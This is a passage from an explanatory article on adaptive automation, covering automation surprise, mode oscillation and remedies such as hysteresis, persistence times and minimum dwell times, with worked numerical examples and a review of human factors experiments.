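# Preventing Mode Oscillation and Automation Surprise in Adaptive Automation

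## What is adaptive automation, and how does it surprise its operators?

Adaptive automation changes its own level, or its share of the work, while the work is going on. For example, an adaptive system might take over part of an air traffic controller's job when traffic builds up and hand it back when traffic thins out, whereas an ordinary autopilot holds the heading its pilot set. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, when engineers called it adaptive aiding. Researchers have since built versions for drone supervision, driving, air traffic control and nuclear power, but few have left the laboratory. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, attributed this to the difficulty of sensing what a person needs at a given moment, and warned that wrong or badly timed help distracts the user and can compromise safety. Researchers are still working towards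 operational versions. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, studied what controllers would need from an adaptive assistant.

The main varieties differ in who starts the change. In adaptive automation the system does, in adaptable automation the operator does by choosing a higher or lower level of help, and in hybrid automation either can. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls all three "adaptive", treats the operator's command as one of the signals that can trigger a change, and reserves "hybrid" for any combination of two or more kinds of signal. The narrower terms are more useful for studying surprise, because an operator who has just commanded a change at least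 knows that it happened, even if they misjudge its effects.

### Modes and triggers

Feigh and colleagues describe an everyday example, a car's map display that reads the car's position and speed and shows street detail at low speed in a city and a wider view at highway speed. These two views are its modes. Strictly, a mode is a state of the system with fixed rules on who does what and who may decide, so the map is a marginal example, since the driver drives in both modes and only the display changes. But it does have a trigger, the measurement or event that makes the system change mode, which here is speed. A driver who sets the scale by hand is instead using the map as adaptable automation.

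O'Hara and Higgins describe the Power Generation Control System in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. It has three modes for normal operation, which they call "configurations." In manual mode, the operator chooses and carries out each control action without help. In semi-automated mode, the system monitors the plant and the operator's actions and gives guidance, but takes no control actions. In automatic mode, it takes control actions itself, except on safety-related equipment, where it prompts the operator to act by hand. Operators choose the mode, but the system switches itself to manual when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change in the plant, such as a reactor scram (an emergency shutdown) or a turbine trip. The design is therefore hybrid, and its one automatic change hands work back to people when they are likely to be busy.

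Designers have several kinds of trigger to choose from:

- **Operator command.** The operator asks for the change. This keeps the operator informed but costs effort, and the effort falls due when the operator is already short of time.
- **Operator state.** Wilson and Russell (2007) took brain, heart and eye-movement readings from people who were supervising four simulated drones. When the readings passed a threshold, the system slowed the targets down and made messages about the drones easier to reach.
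- **Operator performance.** Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) tracked how well students spotted changes on a map during a simulated reconnaissance mission, and switched on automatic target recognition when the score fell below a preset level.
- **System state or event.** A reactor scram is one such event. Some experimenters used the number of targets on the screen as a stand-in for how hard the operator was working.

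A performance trigger acts only after performance has dropped. Readings from the body could in principle give earlier warning, but they change quickly, and speech, emotion and physical movement all disturb them. Researchers also have not agreed on what to check these readings against. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload*, which covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that about 28 percent relied on workload scales that people filled in afterwards. O'Hara and Higgins considered combining signals promising because one could make up for another's weaknesses, but they thought there was too little research to recommend a particular combination.

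For any signal, the designer has to choose the value that triggers a change, which researchers call the invoking threshold. Kaber and colleagues (2005) gave students a simulated air traffic task and a secondary task of monitoring a gauge. The automation came on when a student monitored the gauge poorly, because that meant the main task was using up their attention. It went off again once they monitored the gauge well and so had attention to spare. O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on how to set these thresholds.

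### Why automation should change at all

A fixed level of automation has drawbacks whether it is high or low. At a high level, the operator falls out of the loop, losing track of the situation because the automation is handling it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes. A supervisor who cannot do the machine's job does not know what to look for and cannot take over when needed.

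Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) later measured this effect by pooling 18 experiments. They found what Wickens called the routine-failure trade-off. Automating more of a task improves the joint performance of people and machine while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, and past a certain degree of automation the loss becomes severe. Wickens's explanation is that more automation frees the operator to attend to other things, so awareness of what the automation is doing declines and a fault goes unnoticed for longer. Once operators notice the fault, their workload rises sharply because they have to rebuild a picture of the situation, plan a response and carry it out all at once. Some of this effect appears even in routine flight. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), pilots in the cruise were more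 alert and reacted faster with automatic engine thrust switched off than in fully automated flight, and the rise in their workload was not statistically significant.

A low level of automation can overload operators. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the students who worked without automation noticed the fewest changes on the map and reported the highest workload. Some industries cannot use low automation. NuScale, an American reactor company, plans to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room with a minimum crew of six licensed operators, too few to manage the workload by hand.

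Adaptive automation is meant to solve this problem by giving the operator less help in quiet periods, to keep them involved and in practice, and more help in busy ones. This approach assumes that the system can tell quiet periods from busy ones, and that switching modes does not do more harm than good.

### How well it works

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed 26 experiments on how people perform with varying automation in normal operations. In most of them, students with little training supervised simulated drones or did a simplified version of a professional's job at a desktop computer. In three, the researchers only checked whether a measurement could serve as a trigger, and in five they varied the automation on a fixed schedule or between trials. In at most 18, then, the automation changed in response to the situation or the operator. Several of those compared adaptive automation only with manual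 work. Wilson and Russell's operators, for instance, performed 50 percent better with adaptive help than with none, but constant help might have improved their performance as much.

The more informative experiments compare manual control, fixed automation and adaptive automation. In the one by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants with adaptive automation noticed the most changes and reported the lowest workload, but their situation awareness was no better than under fixed automation. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that high automation helped their students whatever the load, but that switching between modes hurt performance when the load was high, which is when adaptive automation is meant to step in. An experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2013) may partly explain this. Adaptive help improved performance when it matched the mental demands of the task, but when it did not,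 it was much less effective and sometimes added to the workload.

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, with exceptions that the research does not explain, and that its effects on workload and awareness are mixed. They found only one direct test of whether it helps people catch automation failures, a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996). The participants, none of them professional pilots, periodically had to monitor the engines manually, and their monitoring improved by about 66 percent after these manual periods.

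A more recent review, *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), is more positive. It covers 35 studies from 2000 to 2025, selected from 280 database records. All were experiments or near-experiments that compared an adaptive or adaptable system with fixed automation or manual work. Johnson expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

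| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | not stated, but wider |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the pooling. All three intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be unlikely for separate pools of studies and suggests rough approximation. The reported search runs to August 2025, but Johnson presented the paper at a conference in July. The most serious problem is that the comparison group mixes fixed automation with manual work. O'Hara and Higgins expected adaptive automation to lower workload compared with manual work but raise it compared with fixed automation. If they are right, Johnson's workload figure depends on how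 many of each went into the pool, which the paper does not report.

Johnson also concluded that adaptive automation works best when people can override it quickly, but did not report separate estimates for systems with and without a quick override. Together, the two reviews are fair evidence that adaptive automation helps with routine performance in laboratory tasks. They offer much less evidence about failures, and very little about trained professionals at work.

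### Automation surprise

Li and colleagues (2013) had students operate a simulated robot arm under several schemes, including one that let the student change modes and one that changed modes automatically when performance dropped. The students did best when both kinds of change were available. They preferred making the change themselves, partly because the automatic changes sometimes came unexpectedly and confused them.

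Aviation researchers have long called this automation surprise. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, used the term for situations in which an aircraft's automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In the pattern De Boer and Dekker (2017) describe in *Models of Automation Surprise*, the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The crew discovers the mismatch only when they notice odd behaviour, and by then the consequences may already be serious. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, a study of reports that pilots filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, Trippe and Mauro (2015) distinguished unexpected alerts, unexpected control movements and cases in which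 the automation disconnected.

The crew's defence is mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active and what follows from it. People are not good at it. Research that O'Hara and Higgins cite found that operators monitor mode transitions poorly and often do not know that one has taken place. Silva and Hansman (2015) described how the operator's idea of the mode and the real mode come apart:

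- The system changes mode and the operator does not realise it. A conspicuous display of the current mode is the obvious remedy.
- The operator believes that the mode has changed when it has not. Silva and Hansman recommended training and a routine of cross-checking.
- The system changes to one mode while the operator believes that it has changed to another. This may take both the display and the cross-check.

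Accident investigators have found this problem too. The pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed when it was not.

For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to learn how often surprises occur on ordinary flights. They asked each pilot to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The pilots averaged about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every hundred flights at the median of 28 flights a month. In about 90 percent of the surprises the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker reanalysed the answers and estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years on average.

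These are self-reports of events that the pilots noticed and remembered. De Boer and Dekker emphasize that 89 percent of pilots discovered the surprise themselves, while an alerting system warned 7 percent and a colleague told 5 percent. But such data cannot include a mode change that nobody on board noticed, so the survey is a better guide to how often surprises resolve themselves than to how often pilots lose track of the mode.

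The causes are harder to interpret because pilots could tick several, and they gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. They blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of the surprises. Wrong manual input came next at 24 percent, then lack of knowledge of the aircraft's systems at 19 percent. De Boer and Dekker report that too much trust in the automation made up 12 percent and poor awareness of the situation 8 percent, but those are shares of the 315 reasons. As shares of the 180 surprises, they are 21 and 14 percent. If the figures for manual input and lack of knowledge are shares of surprises, like the malfunction figure, pilots named too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

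De Boer and Dekker used the causes pilots reported to decide between two explanations of surprise. In the first, taken from Parasuraman and Manzey, operators come to trust the automation too much, stop checking it and lose awareness of the situation. In the second, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, operators fit what they see into their current understanding and revise it only when the mismatch grows too large. The first explanation favours making people more vigilant, while the second favours better knowledge of the system and practice with ambiguous situations. De Boer and Dekker preferred the second, and one of their results supports it fairly well: 59 percent of the pilots reported no loss of trust after the surprise, whereas under the first explanation even one contradiction can reduce trust considerably. Their argument from causes is weaker. The percentages are mixed, and the argument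 requires reading "system malfunction" as "the pilot did not understand the system", on the ground that aircraft systems rarely fail. That reading may well be right in many cases, but it replaces the cause the pilots ticked with a different one.

The rate of three a year also does not carry over directly to adaptive automation. Airline pilots select many of the modes themselves. A system that changes mode in response to traffic or its operator's heart rate has more occasions to act without being asked, and the operator may be unable to see what triggers the change.

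### Oscillation and surprise

Mode changes go wrong in two ways, surprise and oscillation. Oscillation is repeated switching between modes with no matching change in the situation. O'Hara and Higgins describe the basic case, in which an operator's performance drifts above and below the trigger value every few seconds and the automation changes just as often. Readings from the body make this more likely because they can rise and fall rapidly.

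The car map shows how mode oscillation differs from automation surprise. Suppose the map changes view at 60 kilometres an hour. In traffic moving at about that speed, the view flips back and forth, and by the fifth flip the driver is no longer surprised but still cannot use the map. If the driver instead speeds up once, just before a complicated junction, the street detail disappears. The map has changed only once, and for a good reason, but the driver did not expect it. A steadier trigger would stop the flipping but not the surprise. A warning before each change would reduce the surprise, but in the traffic example it would produce a stream of warnings. Each problem can also make the other worse. Johnson mentions a study in which automation that changed mode too often, or without clear reason, left people wondering whether it was working or broken.

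Designers have four safeguards against these failures. The first two address oscillation. Hysteresis sets a higher threshold for entering a mode than for leaving it, so small fluctuations around a single value don't switch the mode back and forth. A minimum dwell time requires the system to stay in a mode for at least a certain time, which limits how often the mode can change. The other two address surprise. Intent preview tells the operator in advance what the system will do next, when and why. A single-action veto lets the operator block a proposed change with one press or word before it takes effect.

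## Why does adaptive automation switch back and forth?

The car map flips back and forth because the car's speed keeps crossing a single threshold. This problem is harder to solve in many adaptive systems, because they measure something less steady than speed, such as brain activity. Some would oscillate even with perfect measurements, because the help they give lowers the reading that triggered it. Others change mode whenever a sensor drops out or a forecast changes.

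### Noisy measurements

Signals from the brain and heart are the main example of a noisy trigger. In *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*, Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow (2005) describe a Honeywell prototype that estimated foot soldiers' mental load from brain activity, heartbeat, skin conductance and pupil size. They warn that a system that reacts to every swing in these readings can severely disrupt the soldier's work.

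Noise causes the most switching when the true value is close to the threshold. Suppose a system reads the operator's workload every two seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and helps whenever the reading is above 65. The true workload is constant, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true workload is 50, it takes an error of more than 15 points to switch the system on, which happens about once in 740 readings, or every 25 minutes. If the true workload is 65, half the readings fall above the threshold, so each new reading has an even chance of changing the mode, and the system switches about 15 times a minute.

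This assumes each error is independent of the one before. Errors in real body signals can last for several readings, which would slow the switching without stopping it.

Averaging the last ten readings would cut the 15 changes a minute to about four, but it would also delay the response. If the true workload suddenly rose from 50 to 85, the average would take about ten seconds to pass 65. Mathan and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They combined several signals to get a steadier estimate, then took the most frequent result over a period of time. A longer period made the estimate more reliable but delayed the help.

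### Help that removes its own trigger

Now suppose the readings are perfect. The work places a demand of 70 on the operator, and the automation reduces that demand by 20 whenever it is on. The threshold is still 65, and the automation switches on above it and off below it.

| Reading | Automation | Measured workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 70 | Switches on |
| 2 | On | 50 | Switches off |
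| 3 | Off | 70 | Switches on |
| 4 | On | 50 | Switches off |

Demand stays at 70, so the switching never stops. The reading is 50 because the help is working, but the system responds as if demand had fallen.

The system oscillates in the same way at any demand between 65 and 85. Below 65 it never switches on, and above 85 the reading stays over 65 even with help, so the help stays on. The range is 20 points wide because the relief is 20 points, so more effective automation oscillates over a wider range of demand. Averaging the readings delays the switching but does not prevent it, because the average still crosses 65 as it falls from 70 towards 50.

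A designer might try to correct for the relief by adding 20 points to every reading taken while the automation is on. That works only if the relief is about 20 points. An operator who gets 30 points of relief would have a reading of 40 and a corrected reading of 60, and the system would switch the automation off again.

Kaber and Riley observed this kind of relief in an experiment in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), a volume of conference papers. As in Kaber and colleagues' air traffic experiment, the computer called for automation of the main task, here clearing targets from a screen, when a participant monitored a gauge poorly, and for manual control when their monitoring recovered. Some participants had to obey, while others could treat the messages as suggestions. Those who had to obey monitored the gauge significantly better while the automation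 was on, so the automation itself moved their monitoring back towards the level that triggered manual control. The experiment had only six participants, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but some relief is to be expected because automation is meant to relieve its operator.

Handing the work back can also restart the loop. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, imagined a fighter aircraft in which automation briefly takes over a task, conditions settle, and the pilot gets the task back. The effort of resuming the task might be enough to trigger automation again. In the numerical example, suppose demand has fallen to 60, below the threshold, but resuming the task adds 10 points for the first few seconds. The reading is then 70 and the automation comes back on, though the pilot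 would have coped a few seconds later. Scallen and colleagues feared that pilots would find such short episodes so distracting that they would shut the system off.

The loop can be dangerous as well as annoying. Mathan and colleagues pointed out that once help has lowered a soldier's load, signals from the body no longer show how hard the task is. A system that withdraws help based on those signals could therefore return control during a situation the soldier cannot handle.

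### Triggers that the help cannot change

A trigger based on outside demand avoids the loop because the automation's help does not change that demand. Suppose an air traffic system assists the controller whenever there are more than 12 aircraft in the sector. With 14 aircraft, it switches on and makes the controller's job easier, but there are still 14 aircraft. The system therefore stays on until traffic drops to 12 or fewer.

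For this to work, the help must not change the measured quantity. Even a quantity measured outside the operator's body can be affected. The number of unanswered messages looks like a measure of outside demand, but it falls as soon as the automation starts answering them. Wilson and Russell's drone system helped operators by slowing the targets down, so target speed would have been a poor trigger for it. Even the aircraft count would be a poor trigger if the assistance worked by sending aircraft around the sector.

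Triggers based on preset events ignore the operator, a drawback that Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In the air traffic example, a tired controller struggling with ten aircraft would get no help, while a fresh one comfortable with 13 would get it.

In Mathan and colleagues' system, high mental load and the demands of the task together switched the help on, but only the state of the task switched it off. When load was high, for instance, the system held back less urgent radio messages until the soldier indicated that they had caught up on the ones they had missed. Guidance along an unfamiliar route stopped when the soldier arrived. This breaks the loop because a fall in measured load cannot end the help.

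In a test of the system, 13 experienced video game players carried out simulated raids with and without it. They responded to twice as many messages with it. But that comparison measures the value of the whole system, and does not show how much the rule for switching off contributed.

### Sensors that drop out and forecasts that change

A broken or intermittent signal can change the mode even when the true value is far from the threshold. Suppose the operator's workload is 90 and the threshold is 65, but the chest strap that supplies the reading loses contact for a few seconds, three times a minute. If the software records the missing reading as zero, the automation turns off and back on each time, making six mode changes a minute while the operator needs help. The software could instead keep the last good reading until the signal returns, but if the strap has come off completely, the system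 will keep using an old reading.

Gaps like these are routine when measuring brain activity. The software that Bailey and colleagues used threw out any stretch of the recording in which the voltage went too far above a limit that it set for each person before the experiment. Each stretch lasted about two and a half seconds and the software used a sliding 20-second window, so losing one stretch left most of the data in place. A system that used only the latest stretch would have had no data whenever that stretch was thrown out.

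Forecasts cause a similar problem, because a forecast can change while the situation stays the same. Feigh and colleagues include predicted states among the possible triggers for a change, which let the system act before a busy period begins. Suppose the air traffic system counts the aircraft that will be in the sector in 20 minutes, and assists if there are more than 12. Twelve are certain to be there, and a thirteenth will reach the boundary at almost exactly that time. Small revisions to its arrival time can move the count between 12 and 13, switching the mode each time. This oscillation involves no feedback loop, because the trigger is outside demand.

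Forecasting the controller's workload can also bring the loop back. If the software calculates the forecast with the assistance on, it will predict a manageable workload, and the system will turn off the assistance that the forecast depends on.

### Experiments that switched on purpose

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a system with a feedback loop that adjusted the mix of manual and automatic work to keep the operator engaged. They measured engagement with the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) compared several formulas for engagement. The best one divided the power of beta waves by the combined power of the slower alpha and theta waves. Beta activity tends to increase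 with arousal, and theta activity tends to be higher when attention is low, so a higher value should mean a more engaged operator.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students and described the procedure in more detail. The students used a joystick to keep a moving cursor on a target, a task the computer could take over. Under negative feedback, the computer took over when the student's engagement was rising and handed the task back when it was falling. Tracking by hand should raise engagement and watching the computer should lower it, so each mode should soon lead to the other. Positive feedback reversed the rule. Rising engagement kept the student in manual control, which should raise engagement further, so the mode should change less often.

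Pope and colleagues used this difference to choose between the formulas. If a formula measured engagement, it should produce frequent switching under negative feedback and longer spells in one mode under positive feedback. Frequent switching under negative feedback was therefore a sign that the loop worked, and they called this operation "stable" because the loop was supposed to hold engagement steady. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at an even temperature by turning the heating on and off. But the tracking task did not change, so for the person at the joystick this was still oscillation.

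Across three 16-minute trials with students, Freeman found that the formula Pope and colleagues had preferred produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive feedback, as expected. This was useful confirmation because the original study had only six participants. Two other formulas gave no consistent pattern and, if anything, produced more switches under positive feedback.

The students also tracked slightly better under negative feedback. Their average error was 11.07, 8 percent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Performance data were available for only 18 of them, and only from the periods of manual control. More importantly, it is hard to credit the improvement to frequent switching, because the improvement did not depend significantly on the formula, while only one formula reliably produced more switching under negative feedback.

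Freeman's system also had no fixed threshold. It responded to whether engagement was rising or falling, so any reversal could change the mode, even if the student's engagement was at a good level. Freeman suggested this might explain why some of the brain activity did not match the theory's predictions, and recommended trying the actual level of engagement instead.

A later experiment by Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, reported in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (2001), separated the effect of switching modes from the effect of switching at the right time. It divided 36 people into three groups. In the first, each person's own EEG changed the mode. Each person in the second group received the same sequence of changes as someone in the first, regardless of their own EEG, and those in the third received a random sequence. The first group had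 lower tracking error and reported less workload than the other two. Since the second group had switched just as often, the benefit must have come from matching the changes to the person.

Bailey and colleagues also compared people whose EEG controlled the mode with people who received a copy of someone else's sequence of mode changes, but they found no significant difference in performance. Their 40 participants had to track, manage resources and watch for failures of an automated system, so the tasks differed from those in the earlier work. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that well-timed switching helps is therefore mixed, and all of it comes from short sessions with simple tasks.

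### What does frequent switching cost?

To measure how much harm mode changes themselves do, experimenters have to vary how often the mode changes, not just compare one sequence of changes with another. Feigh and colleagues cite two studies that found benefits from short cycles of automation and one that found drawbacks. According to Scallen and colleagues, however, earlier researchers had rarely studied periods shorter than ten minutes, and an oscillating system would produce much shorter ones.

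Scallen and colleagues therefore tested much shorter cycles. Six pilots, with an average of 3,708 flying hours, did three tasks at once in a simulated cockpit: tracking a target with a stick, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level, and resetting lights and gauges when they strayed from normal. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic, alternating equal periods of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots flew each cycle length at three levels of tracking difficulty, in five-minute trials. A change in the display showed them which mode was active.

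Contrary to what the researchers expected, the pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, and their error was significantly lower at 15 seconds than at 60. Cycle length made no significant difference to the fuel or monitoring tasks. But the pilots also reported more time pressure and mental effort at 15 seconds, and Scallen and colleagues concluded that the pilots had tracked better only by working harder. The evidence for extra effort is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because neither increase quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08).

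The design also makes the tracking result hard to interpret, because shorter cycles meant both more changes and shorter spells of manual tracking. When the researchers looked only at the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, cycle length no longer mattered. The extra error in the longer cycles had built up later, as the pilots kept tracking by hand. The advantage of the 15-second cycle may therefore reflect how quickly manual tracking deteriorates rather than any benefit from frequent changes. The experiment also had no condition in which the mode stayed the same throughout, so it could not measure any harm from switching compared with not switching.

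Of the five pilots who completed the final questionnaire, most said that the automation reduced their workload but that they found the changes moderately distracting. Three said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over. In the first 15 seconds after a handover, the pilots also tended to manage their fuel worse when the tracking was harder, though this too fell just short of significance. According to the paper's abstract, the results support the view that very short cycles disrupt performance. The pilots' comments fit that view, but the tracking scores suggest the opposite.

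In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let half of the participants press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. Those who pressed it more often tracked worse and reported more workload. The interruptions from frequent changes could have hurt them, but people who were already struggling would also have had more reason to press the button.

Oscillation in real systems could be worse than in these experiments. The fastest schedule that Scallen and colleagues used changed the mode four times a minute, while the noisy system in the example above would change it about 15 times a minute. Their schedule was also regular, and the display announced each change. Tracking is also easy to resume after an interruption, because a pilot can see at once where the cursor is and start correcting. A controller who takes back a sector has to work out where each aircraft is going and what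 instructions the automation has already given it. Freeman also questioned whether results from tracking would carry over to tasks that need more thought.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) says these drawbacks of hand-overs make regular cycling a problematic long-term strategy. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues' finding that switching hurt performance under high load supports this view. The experiments do not yet show how many changes a minute an operator can tolerate, but Scallen and colleagues thought the risk of instability serious enough to recommend a minimum time before a task could change hands again.

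## How do hysteresis and minimum dwell times stop the switching?

Scallen and colleagues recommended a minimum dwell time, which limits how soon a mode can change again. Two other rules, hysteresis and a persistence time, apply to the trigger itself.

With hysteresis, a system might start helping when the operator's workload passes 65 and stop only when it falls below 55. Between those values, the system stays in its current mode.

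A persistence time is how long the reading must stay past a threshold before the system acts. If it is ten seconds, a four-second spike has no effect. Some papers call this a dwell time, but a minimum dwell time starts when the mode changes, while a persistence time starts when the reading crosses the threshold.

### The rules on one trace

The table below applies each rule separately to the same workload readings, taken every ten seconds. For now, the automation's help has no effect on the readings, so noise is the only problem. Every system begins with the automation off and starts helping above 65. The one with hysteresis stops below 55, and the others stop below 65. The persistence time is ten seconds, which here means two readings in a row, and the minimum dwell time is 40 seconds.

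| Time (s) | Reading | Single threshold | Hysteresis | Persistence time | Minimum dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 10 | 68 | On | On | Off | On |
| 20 | 60 | Off | On | Off | On |
| 30 | 59 | Off | On | Off | On |
| 40 | 58 | Off | On | Off | On |
| 50 | 66 | On | On | Off | On |
| 60 | 63 | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 70 | 67 | On | On | Off | Off |
| 80 | 70 | On | On | On | Off |
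| 90 | 64 | Off | On | On | Off |
| 100 | 68 | On | On | On | On |
| 110 | 63 | Off | On | On | On |
| 120 | 54 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 130 | 52 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 140 | 50 | Off | Off | Off | Off |

With a single threshold and no other rule, the mode changes eight times in just over two minutes. Hysteresis reduces this to two changes because the dips to 64 and 63 stay above the lower threshold. However, hysteresis can also prolong the effect of a stray reading. At the start, one reading of 68 turns the automation on, and it stays on through readings of 60, 59 and 58, which are all too low to have started it.

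The persistence time also reduces the switching to two changes, and the stray reading has no effect. But help starts at 80 seconds, 30 seconds after the workload first rose back above 65.

The minimum dwell time does worst on this trace, with four mode changes. The stray reading turns the automation on, the dip to 63 turns it off, and the dwell time then keeps it off through readings of 67 and 70, when the operator most needs help. A minimum dwell time limits how often the mode changes, but it doesn't help choose the right mode, so it works better as a backup to the other two rules. With all three rules together, the automation comes on at 80 seconds and goes off at 130, and the dwell time never delays a change.

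### How far apart must the thresholds be?

The trace left out the feedback loop. In the earlier example of that loop, demand was 70, the automation's relief was 20 points, and the system switched at 65.

Suppose the designer adds a lower threshold of 55. At a demand of 70, the automation comes on and the reading falls to 50, so the automation goes off again because 50 is below 55. A lower threshold of 48 would stop the loop at this demand, but not at a demand of 66, where the help brings the reading down to 46. The automation starts only at demands above 65, and its help lowers the reading by 20, so the reading with help is always above 45. A lower threshold of 45 or less therefore stops the loop at every demand, if the readings are perfect.

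In symbols, let U be the upper threshold, L the lower one, R the relief and D the demand. The automation comes on when D is above U and goes off when D − R is below L. The mode oscillates at any demand that meets both conditions:

U < D < L + R

No such demand exists once the gap between the thresholds, U − L, is at least as large as the relief, R. A smaller gap still helps a little, since each point of gap shortens the range in which the mode oscillates by one point. That range ran from 65 to 85 with a single threshold, and a lower threshold of 55 narrows it to 65 to 75.

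Noise makes the gap wider. If a reading can be wrong by up to e points, a reading that is e too high can start the automation when the demand is only U − e. A reading that is e too low can then end it. The gap has to cover the relief and the full swing of the error from high to low:

U − L > R + 2e

This is why the lower threshold in the example must be under 45, and how far under depends on the smoothing. The raw readings had a standard deviation of 5 points, so errors of 15 are rare but do occur. Allowing for them requires a gap of 50 points between the thresholds, which puts the lower one under 15, a level few operators would ever reach. Averaging ten readings reduces the standard deviation to about 1.6, and errors then rarely exceed 5 points, so the gap can shrink to 30 and the lower threshold can be just under 35.

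A return threshold of 35 corresponds to a demand of 55, because the reading is 20 points below the demand while the help is on. The operator therefore doesn't have to be nearly idle before the work comes back. Most of the gap between the two thresholds only corrects for this relief, and only the ten points added for noise delay the return of the work.

This holds only if the designer knows the relief. If it is 20 points for some operators and 30 for others, a single setting for everyone has to allow for 30, which puts the lower threshold at 25. An operator who gets 20 points of relief then keeps the automation until demand drops below 45. Designers would do better to measure the relief for each operator, or to use a trigger that the automation does not affect, so that the gap has to cover only the noise.

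### What happens with timers alone

Persistence times alone do not stop the switching if the lower threshold stays at 55. A designer might require the reading to stay above 65 for ten seconds before the automation comes on, and below 55 for 30 seconds before it goes off. With demand still at 70, the automation comes on after ten seconds, the reading drops to 50, and the automation goes off 30 seconds later. Each cycle takes 40 seconds, so there are 90 cycles and 180 mode changes an hour.

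These 180 changes an hour are a tenth of the 1,800 the system would make with no timers and a reading every two seconds, but none of them reflects a change in the work. Longer timers slow the cycle further without ending it. A minimum dwell time of five minutes would cut the changes to 12 an hour, but the operator would face a demand of 70 without help half of the time, for five minutes at a stretch. With the shorter timers, the operator is without help only a quarter of the time, for ten seconds at a stretch. When the thresholds are too close together, a longer dwell time can therefore leave the operator worse off.

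Timers can prevent a switch that hysteresis cannot. When an operator resumes a task, the brief extra effort can push the workload reading over the upper threshold, however low the lower threshold is. This rise won't restart the automation if the reading must stay above the upper threshold for a set persistence time that is longer than the rise.

### How long should a mode last?

Control engineers have studied a similar problem in machines. A *switched system* is one whose equations of motion change when its mode changes, such as a process run by several controllers in turn. Even if each controller is stable alone, meaning that the process settles after a disturbance, switching between them fast enough at the wrong moments can make the process diverge. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, trace a remedy to Morse's 1996 work, which showed that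 a long enough minimum time between switches keeps the whole system stable if every mode is linear and stable.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from where it should settle. While the mode stays the same, this number shrinks at a steady rate. Each mode has its own function, though, so the number can jump when the mode changes. Two quantities then decide the matter:

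- μ is the largest factor by which the number can grow at a change of mode.
- λ is the rate at which it decays within a mode, per second.

After a time τ in one mode the number has shrunk by a factor of e^(−λτ), and the next change can multiply it by μ. It ends up smaller than it started if μ × e^(−λτ) is below 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition on the time between switches:

τ > ln(μ) / λ

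Hespanha and Morse's theorem refers to some sufficiently long time and does not state this formula, but the formula follows from their inequalities, in which the decay rate appears as 2λ₀. *Affine characterizations of minimum and mode-dependent dwell-times for uncertain linear switched systems* (2012) likewise interprets such conditions as allowing a jump at a switch if the number has fallen far enough beforehand. It also notes that a sharper test exists, so the formula is a safe estimate and a shorter time may sometimes be enough.

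Suppose a handover triples an operator's error, such as the distance between a tracked cursor and its target, and the error then halves every ten seconds. Here μ is 3, and λ is ln(2)/10, or about 0.069 per second. The minimum time between handovers is ln(3)/0.069, or about 16 seconds. With handovers every ten seconds, the error would triple and then only halve, so it would grow by half each time. With handovers every 20 seconds, it would triple and then fall to a quarter of that peak, which is three quarters of its starting value.

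Hespanha and Morse's own contribution was to relax the minimum. Their *average* dwell time allows some switches to come close together as long as switching is slow over the long run. The number of switches in any period of length T may not exceed

N₀ + T/τ

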